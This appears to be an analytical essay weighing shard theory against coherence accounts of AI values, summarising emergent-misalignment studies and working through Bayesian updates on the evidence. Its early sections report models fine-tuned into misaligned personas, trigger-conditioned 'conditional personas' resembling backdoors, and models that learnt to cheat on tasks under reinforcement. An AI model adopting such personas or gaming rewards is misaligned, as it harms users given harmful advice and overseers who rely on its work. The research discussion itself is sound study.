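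Vetter and colleagues tested whether such features cause the behaviour. They took models without harmful fine-tuning, picked features that looked relevant, and added them to the network's activity as it ran. One feature, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or evil assistant. Adding it alone made 62 per cent of the answers misaligned, far more than harmful fine-tuning did. This feature was exceptional, and only about a fifth of those they picked had any such effect, but randomly chosen features almost never did. A misaligned character was therefore available in the network before anyone trained it to give harmful advice.

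That supports the shard reply, but it supports the persona explanation at least as well. It also suggests that prediction matters more than reward, since models presumably learnt these characters by predicting text. The researchers searched a million web documents for passages that activated the features and found stories of villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning models on these human-written stories didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did.

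One explanation is that training the assistant's own answers changes the assistant, while text about a villain only adds to its knowledge. This fits the shard account, which says that training strengthens what an agent does. But the two kinds of text also differed in their phrasing, and Vetter and colleagues can't tell which difference was responsible. They also didn't know what was in the models' pre-training data, so the million documents are a stand-in for it.

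### Contexts that follow the training data

Emergent misalignment varied with context even in the original experiment. Its rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent when Betley and colleagues made the questions look more like programming tasks. Dubiński and colleagues followed this up by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones.

In their neatest experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20 per cent of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. They then asked the model ordinary questions in two versions. When the user was bored on a road trip, none of the answers were misaligned, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent were. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model again gave no misaligned answers, but when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the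 time.

These rates are low, and each is based on about a hundred answers. Still, the comparison is close to the one needed to test the shard account, because the road trip and fishing trip requests are similar, but only one resembles the situations in which training favoured harm.

The effect was much larger with insecure code. The researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without a line telling them to format their answers as text in the programming language Python. GPT-4o's average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent without the line, even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, but was 22.3 per cent with the line when only 20 per cent were. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, with a rate below 2.1 per cent without the line and 31.2 per cent with it.

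So the same insecure code can have broad or narrow effects, depending on what else is in the training data. In the original experiment, nothing in the fine-tuning data taught GPT-4o to behave differently outside programming, so the simplest change was a general one. That change would have fit the helpful conversations poorly, so when they were included, the model learnt to tie its bad behaviour to signs of programming. This largely reconciles the fish recipes with the finding that general misalignment is easier to learn. Commercial models learn from many kinds of example, so some of their values could well depend on context in the way the shard account describes.

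However, the context triggered a broad change in behaviour. In a programming format, the models wrote bad code, but they also gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas". On this view, training history determines when a character appears, and the character comes with many attitudes that nobody trained in that context. Shard theory explains when the character appears better than it explains the range of attitudes that come with it.

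The contexts weren't always easy to predict, either. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format, and an instruction during training told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After training, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when asked for the unusual format without the instruction. With the instruction, they did so nearly every time. They also did so fairly often when the instruction told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. When it told them to be funny while roleplaying, the rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across models that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

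The models apparently responded to shared words more than to shared meaning. Shard theory's prediction works for fish and road trips but fails for less obvious cases because the theory has no measure of similarity.

### Tracing behaviour to rewards

In all these experiments, the models learnt from examples, whereas the shard account is about reinforcement. The closest test with rewards is a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. Models learnt through reinforcement to cheat on their tasks and became broadly misaligned. Further reinforcement for good behaviour in chat-like conversations removed the misalignment in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Reward changed behaviour much more in the settings where the developers applied it than elsewhere, as the shard account predicts.

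Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

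OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit also spread to other responses, where mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion. If the rate doubled from 8 to 16 per cent of Nerdy responses and from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the rest, the reward would have added 8 percentage points where it applied and 0.1 points elsewhere. The shard account predicts a difference in probability, so it would easily pass on these figures. Part of the spread may also have come from developers reusing rewarded responses as examples in later training, so that other personalities learnt the habit directly. Mentioning goblins in metaphors is a habit of style, however, which is quite different from a value.

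OpenAI knew which rewards it had given, but tracing a behaviour back to the training that caused it is much harder, as Nautiyal (2026) found with a small Qwen model in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. Nautiyal used reinforcement to plant a behaviour with a known cause, then tested whether standard methods could identify the training steps responsible. They did much better than chance. However, picking the steps that changed the network most, without looking at the behaviour, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. When Nautiyal controlled for how fluent the model's responses were, the results for individual responses varied from run to run.

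A statistical trace alone would therefore not be enough to show that a particular reward taught Claude to favour bigger themes in school essays. Anthropic could test this by training a copy without the suspected reward and checking whether the flip disappears.

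## Working through the update

Until a developer retrains a model without a suspected reward, we have to learn from context shifts using findings that fit several explanations. Philosophers study how to reason from such evidence in confirmation theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly describes as the search for plausible models of non-deductive reasoning. One such model is the odds calculation about the neighbours' missing car, which also works for AI values if we can supply the probabilities. Nobody has measured them, so every input below is illustrative.

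### Two hypotheses, each with its own negation

Let S be the hypothesis that present training forms context-bound values, and let C be the hypothesis that advanced reflective agents become nearly consistent, acting approximately as if they maximised one utility function. Let E be the finding that models' choices shift with context.

S and C could both be true or both be false, and Turner accepts both, at least for a wide range of agents. Suppose someone instead assumes that exactly one is true, starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, and gives E a probability of 0.9 if S is true and 0.3 if C is true. The likelihood ratio is 3, so S rises to 0.75 and C falls to 0.25. This calculation is valid only if the assumption is correct. Someone who treats S and C as exclusive will lower C every time S goes up, even if the evidence has nothing to do with advanced agents.

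The right comparison for each hypothesis is with its own negation. Not-S covers every way present training could fail to form context-bound values, and not-C is the claim that advanced reflective agents stay substantially inconsistent. Because S and C overlap, their credences can add up to more than 1 after updating.

E should mean shifts clearly larger than those from rewording the question, like the shifts in country rankings. If it meant only that something measurable changes, it would be nearly certain on every hypothesis, and we would learn almost nothing from finding it. For example, in a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts in five settings and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The order of the models on these scores changed with the setting, but the typical difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

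### How far context shifts support S

Suppose E has a probability of 0.9 if S is true and 0.5 if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists the odds form of Bayes' theorem among its main rules of inference. With a starting credence of 0.5, it gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}S \mid E)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 1.8,$$

which is a credence of 0.64. Few people would quarrel with the 0.9, since context-bound values ought to produce context shifts. The 0.5 is much more doubtful, because personas and real differences between situations can produce them too. If these rival explanations together predict E with a probability of 0.8, the ratio is only 1.125 and S rises to 0.53.

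This number is hard to settle because the negation of a hypothesis is often a bundle of specific alternatives, as Sober (2004) points out in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*. The probability of the evidence given the bundle is an average of its probabilities under each alternative, weighted by how probable that alternative is if the hypothesis is false. Often nobody has an objective basis for the weights, such as how probable each possible replacement for Newton's theory is if Newton's theory is false.

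Suppose that not-S contains just two alternatives. Either the model imitates characters from its training text, in which case E has a probability of 0.9, or it has one general disposition that hardly depends on context, in which case E has a probability of 0.1. If the two are equally probable given not-S, the average is 0.5. If imitation has a weight of seven eighths, the average is

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.1 = 0.8.$$

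So two people can agree on what each explanation predicts and still disagree about whether the probability of S given E is 0.64 or 0.53, because they disagree about how common imitation would be if S were false.

Some evidence from factual questions favours the higher figure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on four comparison tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. In all four tasks, the choices did not fit a single ranking with equal noise on every item, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. In most cases, a mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice, predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single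 ranking.

For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the inferred rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. Presumably this has nothing to do with how much the model values Denver. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion". A model can therefore behave as if it had several conflicting rankings without any of them being a value. The context didn't change here, so this isn't E itself, but Trhlik and colleagues also found context shifts on factual questions. Both findings make it more plausible that E would occur if S were false.

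The test for a single ranking is stricter than a search for cycles, though. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In Thurstone's model, preferences can break this rule without forming a cycle when some items are noisier than others. If A, B and C have means of 1.2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 1.5, 0.5 and 1, A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 81 per cent of the time, and A beats C only 75 per cent of the time. Uneven noise could therefore explain part of the result, but not a real cycle, such as the one in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

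### Blaming the theory or the assumption

C makes a prediction about Claude Sonnet 4.6 only if we assume that Claude is already an advanced reflective agent. The probability of this assumption, M, is the membership probability $b$.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem emphasised that physical theories predict observations only together with auxiliary assumptions. If a prediction fails, the theory or the assumptions could be at fault. This is called the Duhem–Quine problem, after Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it as a case in which evidence leaves the choice of theory open.

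Sober's examples come from astronomy. Newton's theory, together with the assumption that there were seven planets, gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Two astronomers kept the theory but assumed there was an eighth planet, and observers then found Neptune. One of the two, Le Verrier, was among those who tried the same with Mercury, proposing an unseen planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it. Astronomers couldn't tell from the anomalous observations alone whether the theory or the assumed number of planets was wrong.

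Let $p_1$ be the probability of E if C and M are both true, and let $p_0$ be its probability otherwise. With illustrative values of 0.3 and 0.8, the four combinations are:

| Probability of E | M: present models are advanced reflective agents | Not-M |
|---|---|---|
| C: such agents become nearly consistent | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Not-C | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 0.3 is well above zero because a consistent agent can still choose differently when situations really differ, like the doctor who is blunt with a colleague and gentle with a patient. The table also simplifies by assuming, for instance, that if C is false, advanced reflective agents shift with context as often as other systems do.

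If M is as probable given C as given not-C, the likelihood ratio for C follows in two steps. Given C, a model belongs to the class with probability $b$ and doesn't with probability $1 - b$, so

$$P(E \mid C) = b\,p_1 + (1 - b)\,p_0.$$

Given not-C, the probability is $p_0$ whether or not the model belongs. Dividing gives

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}C)} = \frac{b\,p_1 + (1 - b)\,p_0}{p_0} = 1 - b\left(1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}\right).$$

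If $b$ is 0, the ratio is 1 and E is no evidence about C. If $b$ is 1, the ratio is $p_1/p_0$, as it would be if everyone knew that present models belonged to the class. For the values in the table and a starting credence of 0.5:

| $b$ | Likelihood ratio | C after E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

People who agree about everything except $b$ can therefore disagree about whether context shifts matter to the coherence account at all. $p_1$ also makes a large difference. For Claude's essay flip, $p_1$ could be 0.7, because a consistent model might well have picked the bigger theme to suit an essay. With $b$ at 0.5, C would then fall only to 0.48.

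### How the blame divides

E can also lower the probability of M. If C and M both start at 0.5, E lowers each to 0.41. If C starts at 0.5 but M starts at 0.1, C falls to 0.48 and M to 0.07. The odds of M, the less probable of the two, then fall by a larger proportion.

Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of C and gives M a probability of 0.5. After E, they are still almost 99 per cent sure of C, but the probability of M has dropped to 0.28. The arithmetic is sound, but whether it is reasonable to count E against M rather than C depends on what justified the 99 per cent.

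Sober uses an example to argue against holism, the view that evidence against a theory and an assumption together can't affect one differently from the other. A man called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, and nobody knows which of two test kits the clinic used. If he has the disease, the probability of a positive result is 99.7 per cent with one kit and 99.0 per cent with the other. If he doesn't, it is 0.2 or 0.5 per cent, depending on the kit. The result alone strongly favours tuberculosis whichever kit was used, but it provides very little evidence about which kit that was.

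The table for E is much less helpful than Newman's. It has one low entry and three equal ones, so E counts against C and M together but doesn't favour any of the other three combinations over the others. Going further requires some other reason to believe or doubt M. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020), a survey of philosophers' solutions, reaches the same conclusion about the problem in general. It argues that people can assign blame after a failed test only with additional information about the system being tested. For a language model, that would include whether it can see its earlier choices and whether it can change how it makes later ones.

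### The indirect route through S

E might also bear on C by way of S. Someone like DragonGod, who thinks contextual values resist merging, will consider C less probable if S is true. Suppose C has a probability of 0.45 given S and 0.55 given not-S, and that E tells us nothing about C except through S. With S at 0.5, C starts at 0.5. When E raises S to 0.64, C becomes

$$0.64 \times 0.45 + 0.36 \times 0.55 \approx 0.49.$$

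The change in C is the change in S multiplied by the gap between 0.45 and 0.55. Since S rose by 0.14 and the gap is 0.1, C falls by 0.014. Even if S were certain, C would fall only to 0.45. If the rival explanations limit S to 0.53, C falls by only 0.003.

This route has a larger effect when the gap is wider. If C has a probability of 0.2 given S and 0.8 given not-S, the same evidence lowers the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.41, about as much as the direct route does with $b$ at 0.5. But a gap that wide assumes that context-bound values seldom merge, and DragonGod and Turner disagree about whether they do. Someone who thinks context-bound values are as likely as any others to become consistent has no gap, so this route doesn't change their probability for C.

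### The symmetry rule

A low $b$ protects C from findings of inconsistency, but it also limits how much findings of consistency can support C. Suppose researchers had found not-E, meaning that choices stayed the same across contexts. The same reasoning gives

$$\frac{P(\text{not-}E \mid C)}{P(\text{not-}E \mid \text{not-}C)} = 1 + b\,\frac{p_0 - p_1}{1 - p_0}.$$

With the same illustrative inputs, the two possible findings would have these effects on a credence of 0.5:

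| $b$ | C after context shifts | C after consistent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Both effects shrink as $b$ falls and vanish at 0, so anyone who sets $b$ low to discount findings of inconsistency must also discount findings of consistency. Someone is using two different values of $b$ if they dismiss shifting choices because language models are the wrong kind of system, but then cite an orderly ranking from the same kind of test as a sign of emerging coherence.

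There is a simple check on this. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the average of the credences one might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the present credence. With $b$ at 0.5, the overall probability of E is 0.675, and

$$0.675 \times 0.407 + 0.325 \times 0.692 = 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.5.$$

Someone who used 0.1 for $b$ after context shifts and 0.9 after consistent choices would fail the check. With the overall probability of E at 0.775, as it is when $b$ is 0.1, their average would be

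$$0.775 \times 0.484 + 0.225 \times 0.765 \approx 0.55.$$

They could expect to become more confident of C before seeing any results. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee described to illustrate this fault. If an accused woman fled, that proved her guilt, but so did staying, because the devil was said to have detained her. According to the essay, this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

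With $b$ at 0.5, context shifts lower C by 0.09 and consistent choices raise it by 0.19. The amounts differ because context shifts were about twice as likely as consistent choices. According to LessWrong's entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

A model that remembers its earlier choices may deserve a higher $b$ than one that answers each question in a new conversation, but the higher value applies whatever the results. Observing consistent choices can also raise $b$. If M starts at 0.1 and C at 0.5, not-E raises M to 0.20, because a consistent model is more likely to be the kind of agent that C describes. A later inconsistency in the same kind of model would then be stronger evidence than before.

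### Why similar studies don't multiply

If one study of context shifts has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for S, three studies might seem to have a ratio of

$$1.8 \times 1.8 \times 1.8 \approx 5.8,$$

which takes S from 0.5 to 0.85. This is correct only if the studies are independent both when S is true and when it is false. In other words, if we knew whether S was true, one study's result would have to tell us nothing more about the next.

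That fails even for studies that share no questions or models. Take the version of not-S that is half imitation and half general disposition. Imitation predicts a context shift with a probability of 0.9 in each study and a general disposition with a probability of 0.1. If the studies are independent given each of these explanations, the probability of three context shifts under not-S is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365.$$

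Under S, the probability of all three results is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, not 5.8, and the probability of S rises only to 0.67. The first study already makes a general disposition improbable, so nearly all the remaining probability of not-S is on imitation. Imitation predicts later context shifts as well as S does, so even a hundred more such studies wouldn't raise the ratio above 2.

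An experiment that distinguishes S from imitation would be more informative. Suppose researchers trained a model with known rewards and found that its shifts followed those rewards. If this result had a probability of 0.6 under S and 0.2 under imitation, it would multiply the odds by 3. After the three context studies, it would raise the probability of S from 0.67 to 0.86, which is about what the faulty multiplication gave without this experiment.

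Real studies often share materials and methods as well as an explanation. Trhlik and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues both took their outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues compiled, and all three studies used forced choices. If unusual wording in some of the outcomes pushes models towards certain answers, it could distort the results of all three studies.

For this reason, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, add more to the 2025 findings than another test on the old list would. They gave 20 models from ten providers a choice between tasks, then had each model start on the task it picked. The choices were between shorter and longer versions of the same task, between questions to answer (many from Quora), or between pieces of professional work, such as jobs in finance or real estate. As in the earlier study, more capable models had fewer cycles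 and stronger preferences. The items were new, and a choice at least determined what the model did next. The two studies still aren't fully independent, because both tested models that developers trained in broadly similar ways. A concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, found only moderate coherence in choices of this kind.

### Good fits and gains from reasoning

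The same formula works for findings that favour C. Suppose $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_0$ is 0.6 for a good utility fit. The ratio is above 1 because $p_1$ is now larger than $p_0$. With $b$ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.25, and the probability of C rises from 0.5 to 0.56.

Most of the argument is again about $p_0$. A model could rank outcomes in an orderly way because it has learnt what people generally consider good news. The order could also come from how language models produce a choice. The model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities, and the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that one regularity of standard choice models therefore holds automatically for a fixed prompt. This explains little of the 2025 result, since each pair of outcomes was a different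 prompt and the calculation doesn't force scores to agree across prompts. But a researcher who used only one prompt could mistake this regularity for coherent values. If the ordinary explanations together put $p_0$ at 0.8, a good fit raises C only to 0.52 when $b$ is 0.5.

A good fit is weak evidence against S, because the test usually keeps the context fixed, and a model with context-bound values could be quite orderly within one context. If a good fit has a probability of 0.6 given S and 0.7 given not-S, then seeing one lowers the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.46.

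Wang and colleagues found one preference that fits the shard account less well. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so a simple reinforcement account would predict no such aversion. A defender of S could answer that a model makes fewer mistakes on a short list and so earns reward more reliably, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

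The third finding is that reasoning makes most models more consistent. A model that writes out its thoughts has more chance to weigh the options, so suppose that $p_1$ is 0.8 and $p_0$ is 0.6. With $b$ at 0.5, C rises to 0.54. For S, suppose the finding is equally probable either way, so S stays the same.

A much larger gap between $p_1$ and $p_0$ would be hard to justify, since the models couldn't see their earlier answers. Ajayi and colleagues also report that reasoning helped least on the subjects where models were most inconsistent. For GPT-5.4 Standard, it raised the share of passing curves from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. If reasoning worked by removing conflicts, one might expect larger gains where there were more conflicts. However, the religion figure comes from a single ladder, and across the three sizes of GPT-5.4, the least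 consistent model gained the most.

Here are the results for all three findings, each taken separately from a starting credence of 0.5:

| Finding | S | C, $b = 0.1$ | C, $b = 0.5$ | C, $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices shift with context | 0.53 to 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| One utility function fits well | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Reasoning increases consistency | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

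Combining them takes some care. With $b$ at 0.5, the separate ratios for C are 0.69, 1.25 and 1.17. Their product is almost exactly 1, which suggests that the findings cancel out. But multiplying them treats M as if it were settled afresh for every finding. If the models and setups are similar enough to share one answer, either they all belong to the class or none of them do. If they belong, the ratios of $p_1$ to $p_0$ apply in full:

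$$\frac{0.3}{0.8} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} \times \frac{0.8}{0.6} = 0.75.$$

If they don't belong, the ratio is 1. With $b$ at 0.5, the combined ratio is the average of the two, 0.875, and C falls to 0.47. C falls to 0.49 with $b$ at 0.1, and to 0.44 with $b$ at 0.9. S doesn't depend on M, so we can multiply its ratios if the findings are otherwise independent. S then ends at 0.61 if the rival explanations predict context shifts with a probability of 0.5, and at 0.49 if that probability is 0.8.

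### Invented numbers

All these inputs are made up, so the second decimal place of a result is not meaningful. Sober raises a deeper objection to Bayesian solutions of Duhem's problem. If the probabilities are only somebody's degrees of belief, the calculation gives other people no reason to blame either the theory or the assumption more than the other. He therefore prefers to compare only how probable each combination of theory and assumption makes the evidence, when those probabilities have an objective basis, as they do for a tuberculosis test that a company has tried on 2,000 people. Nobody has a comparable basis for advanced reflective agents.

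The objection rules out treating 0.41 as an estimate of how probable the coherence account is. But Sober also notes that the formal treatments need only ranges or inequalities, not exact values, and some of the results above hold over very wide ranges. Since $p_1$ can't be negative, the likelihood ratio for C after any finding is at least $1 - b$. Someone who starts at 0.5 and puts $b$ at 0.1 or less will therefore end no lower than 0.47, whatever they think of $p_1$ and $p_0$, even if a consistent agent could never have produced the finding.

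Trying other values can also show where a conclusion is fragile. A low $b$ doesn't limit evidence for C in the way it limits evidence against C. If inconsistency were nearly universal outside the class, with $p_0$ at 0.99 and $p_1$ at 0.3, then consistent choices would have a ratio of 7.9 even with $b$ at 0.1, and C would rise from 0.5 to 0.89. A low $b$ alone is therefore not enough reason to dismiss all future findings of consistency, because their weight also depends on how surprising they would be.

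Conflicts between beliefs are also easier to see when the beliefs are stated as numbers. A person with C at 0.5, $b$ at 0.1, $p_1$ at 0.3 and $p_0$ at 0.8 must give E an overall probability of 0.775. If they also have S at 0.5 and give E a probability of 0.9 under S, they must give it 0.65 under not-S, because the average of 0.9 and 0.65 is 0.775. They can't set the probability under not-S to 0.5 when they want context shifts to support the shard account and to 0.8 when they don't. With 0.65, observing E raises S to 0.58, and they would have to change one of their other inputs to get a different figure.
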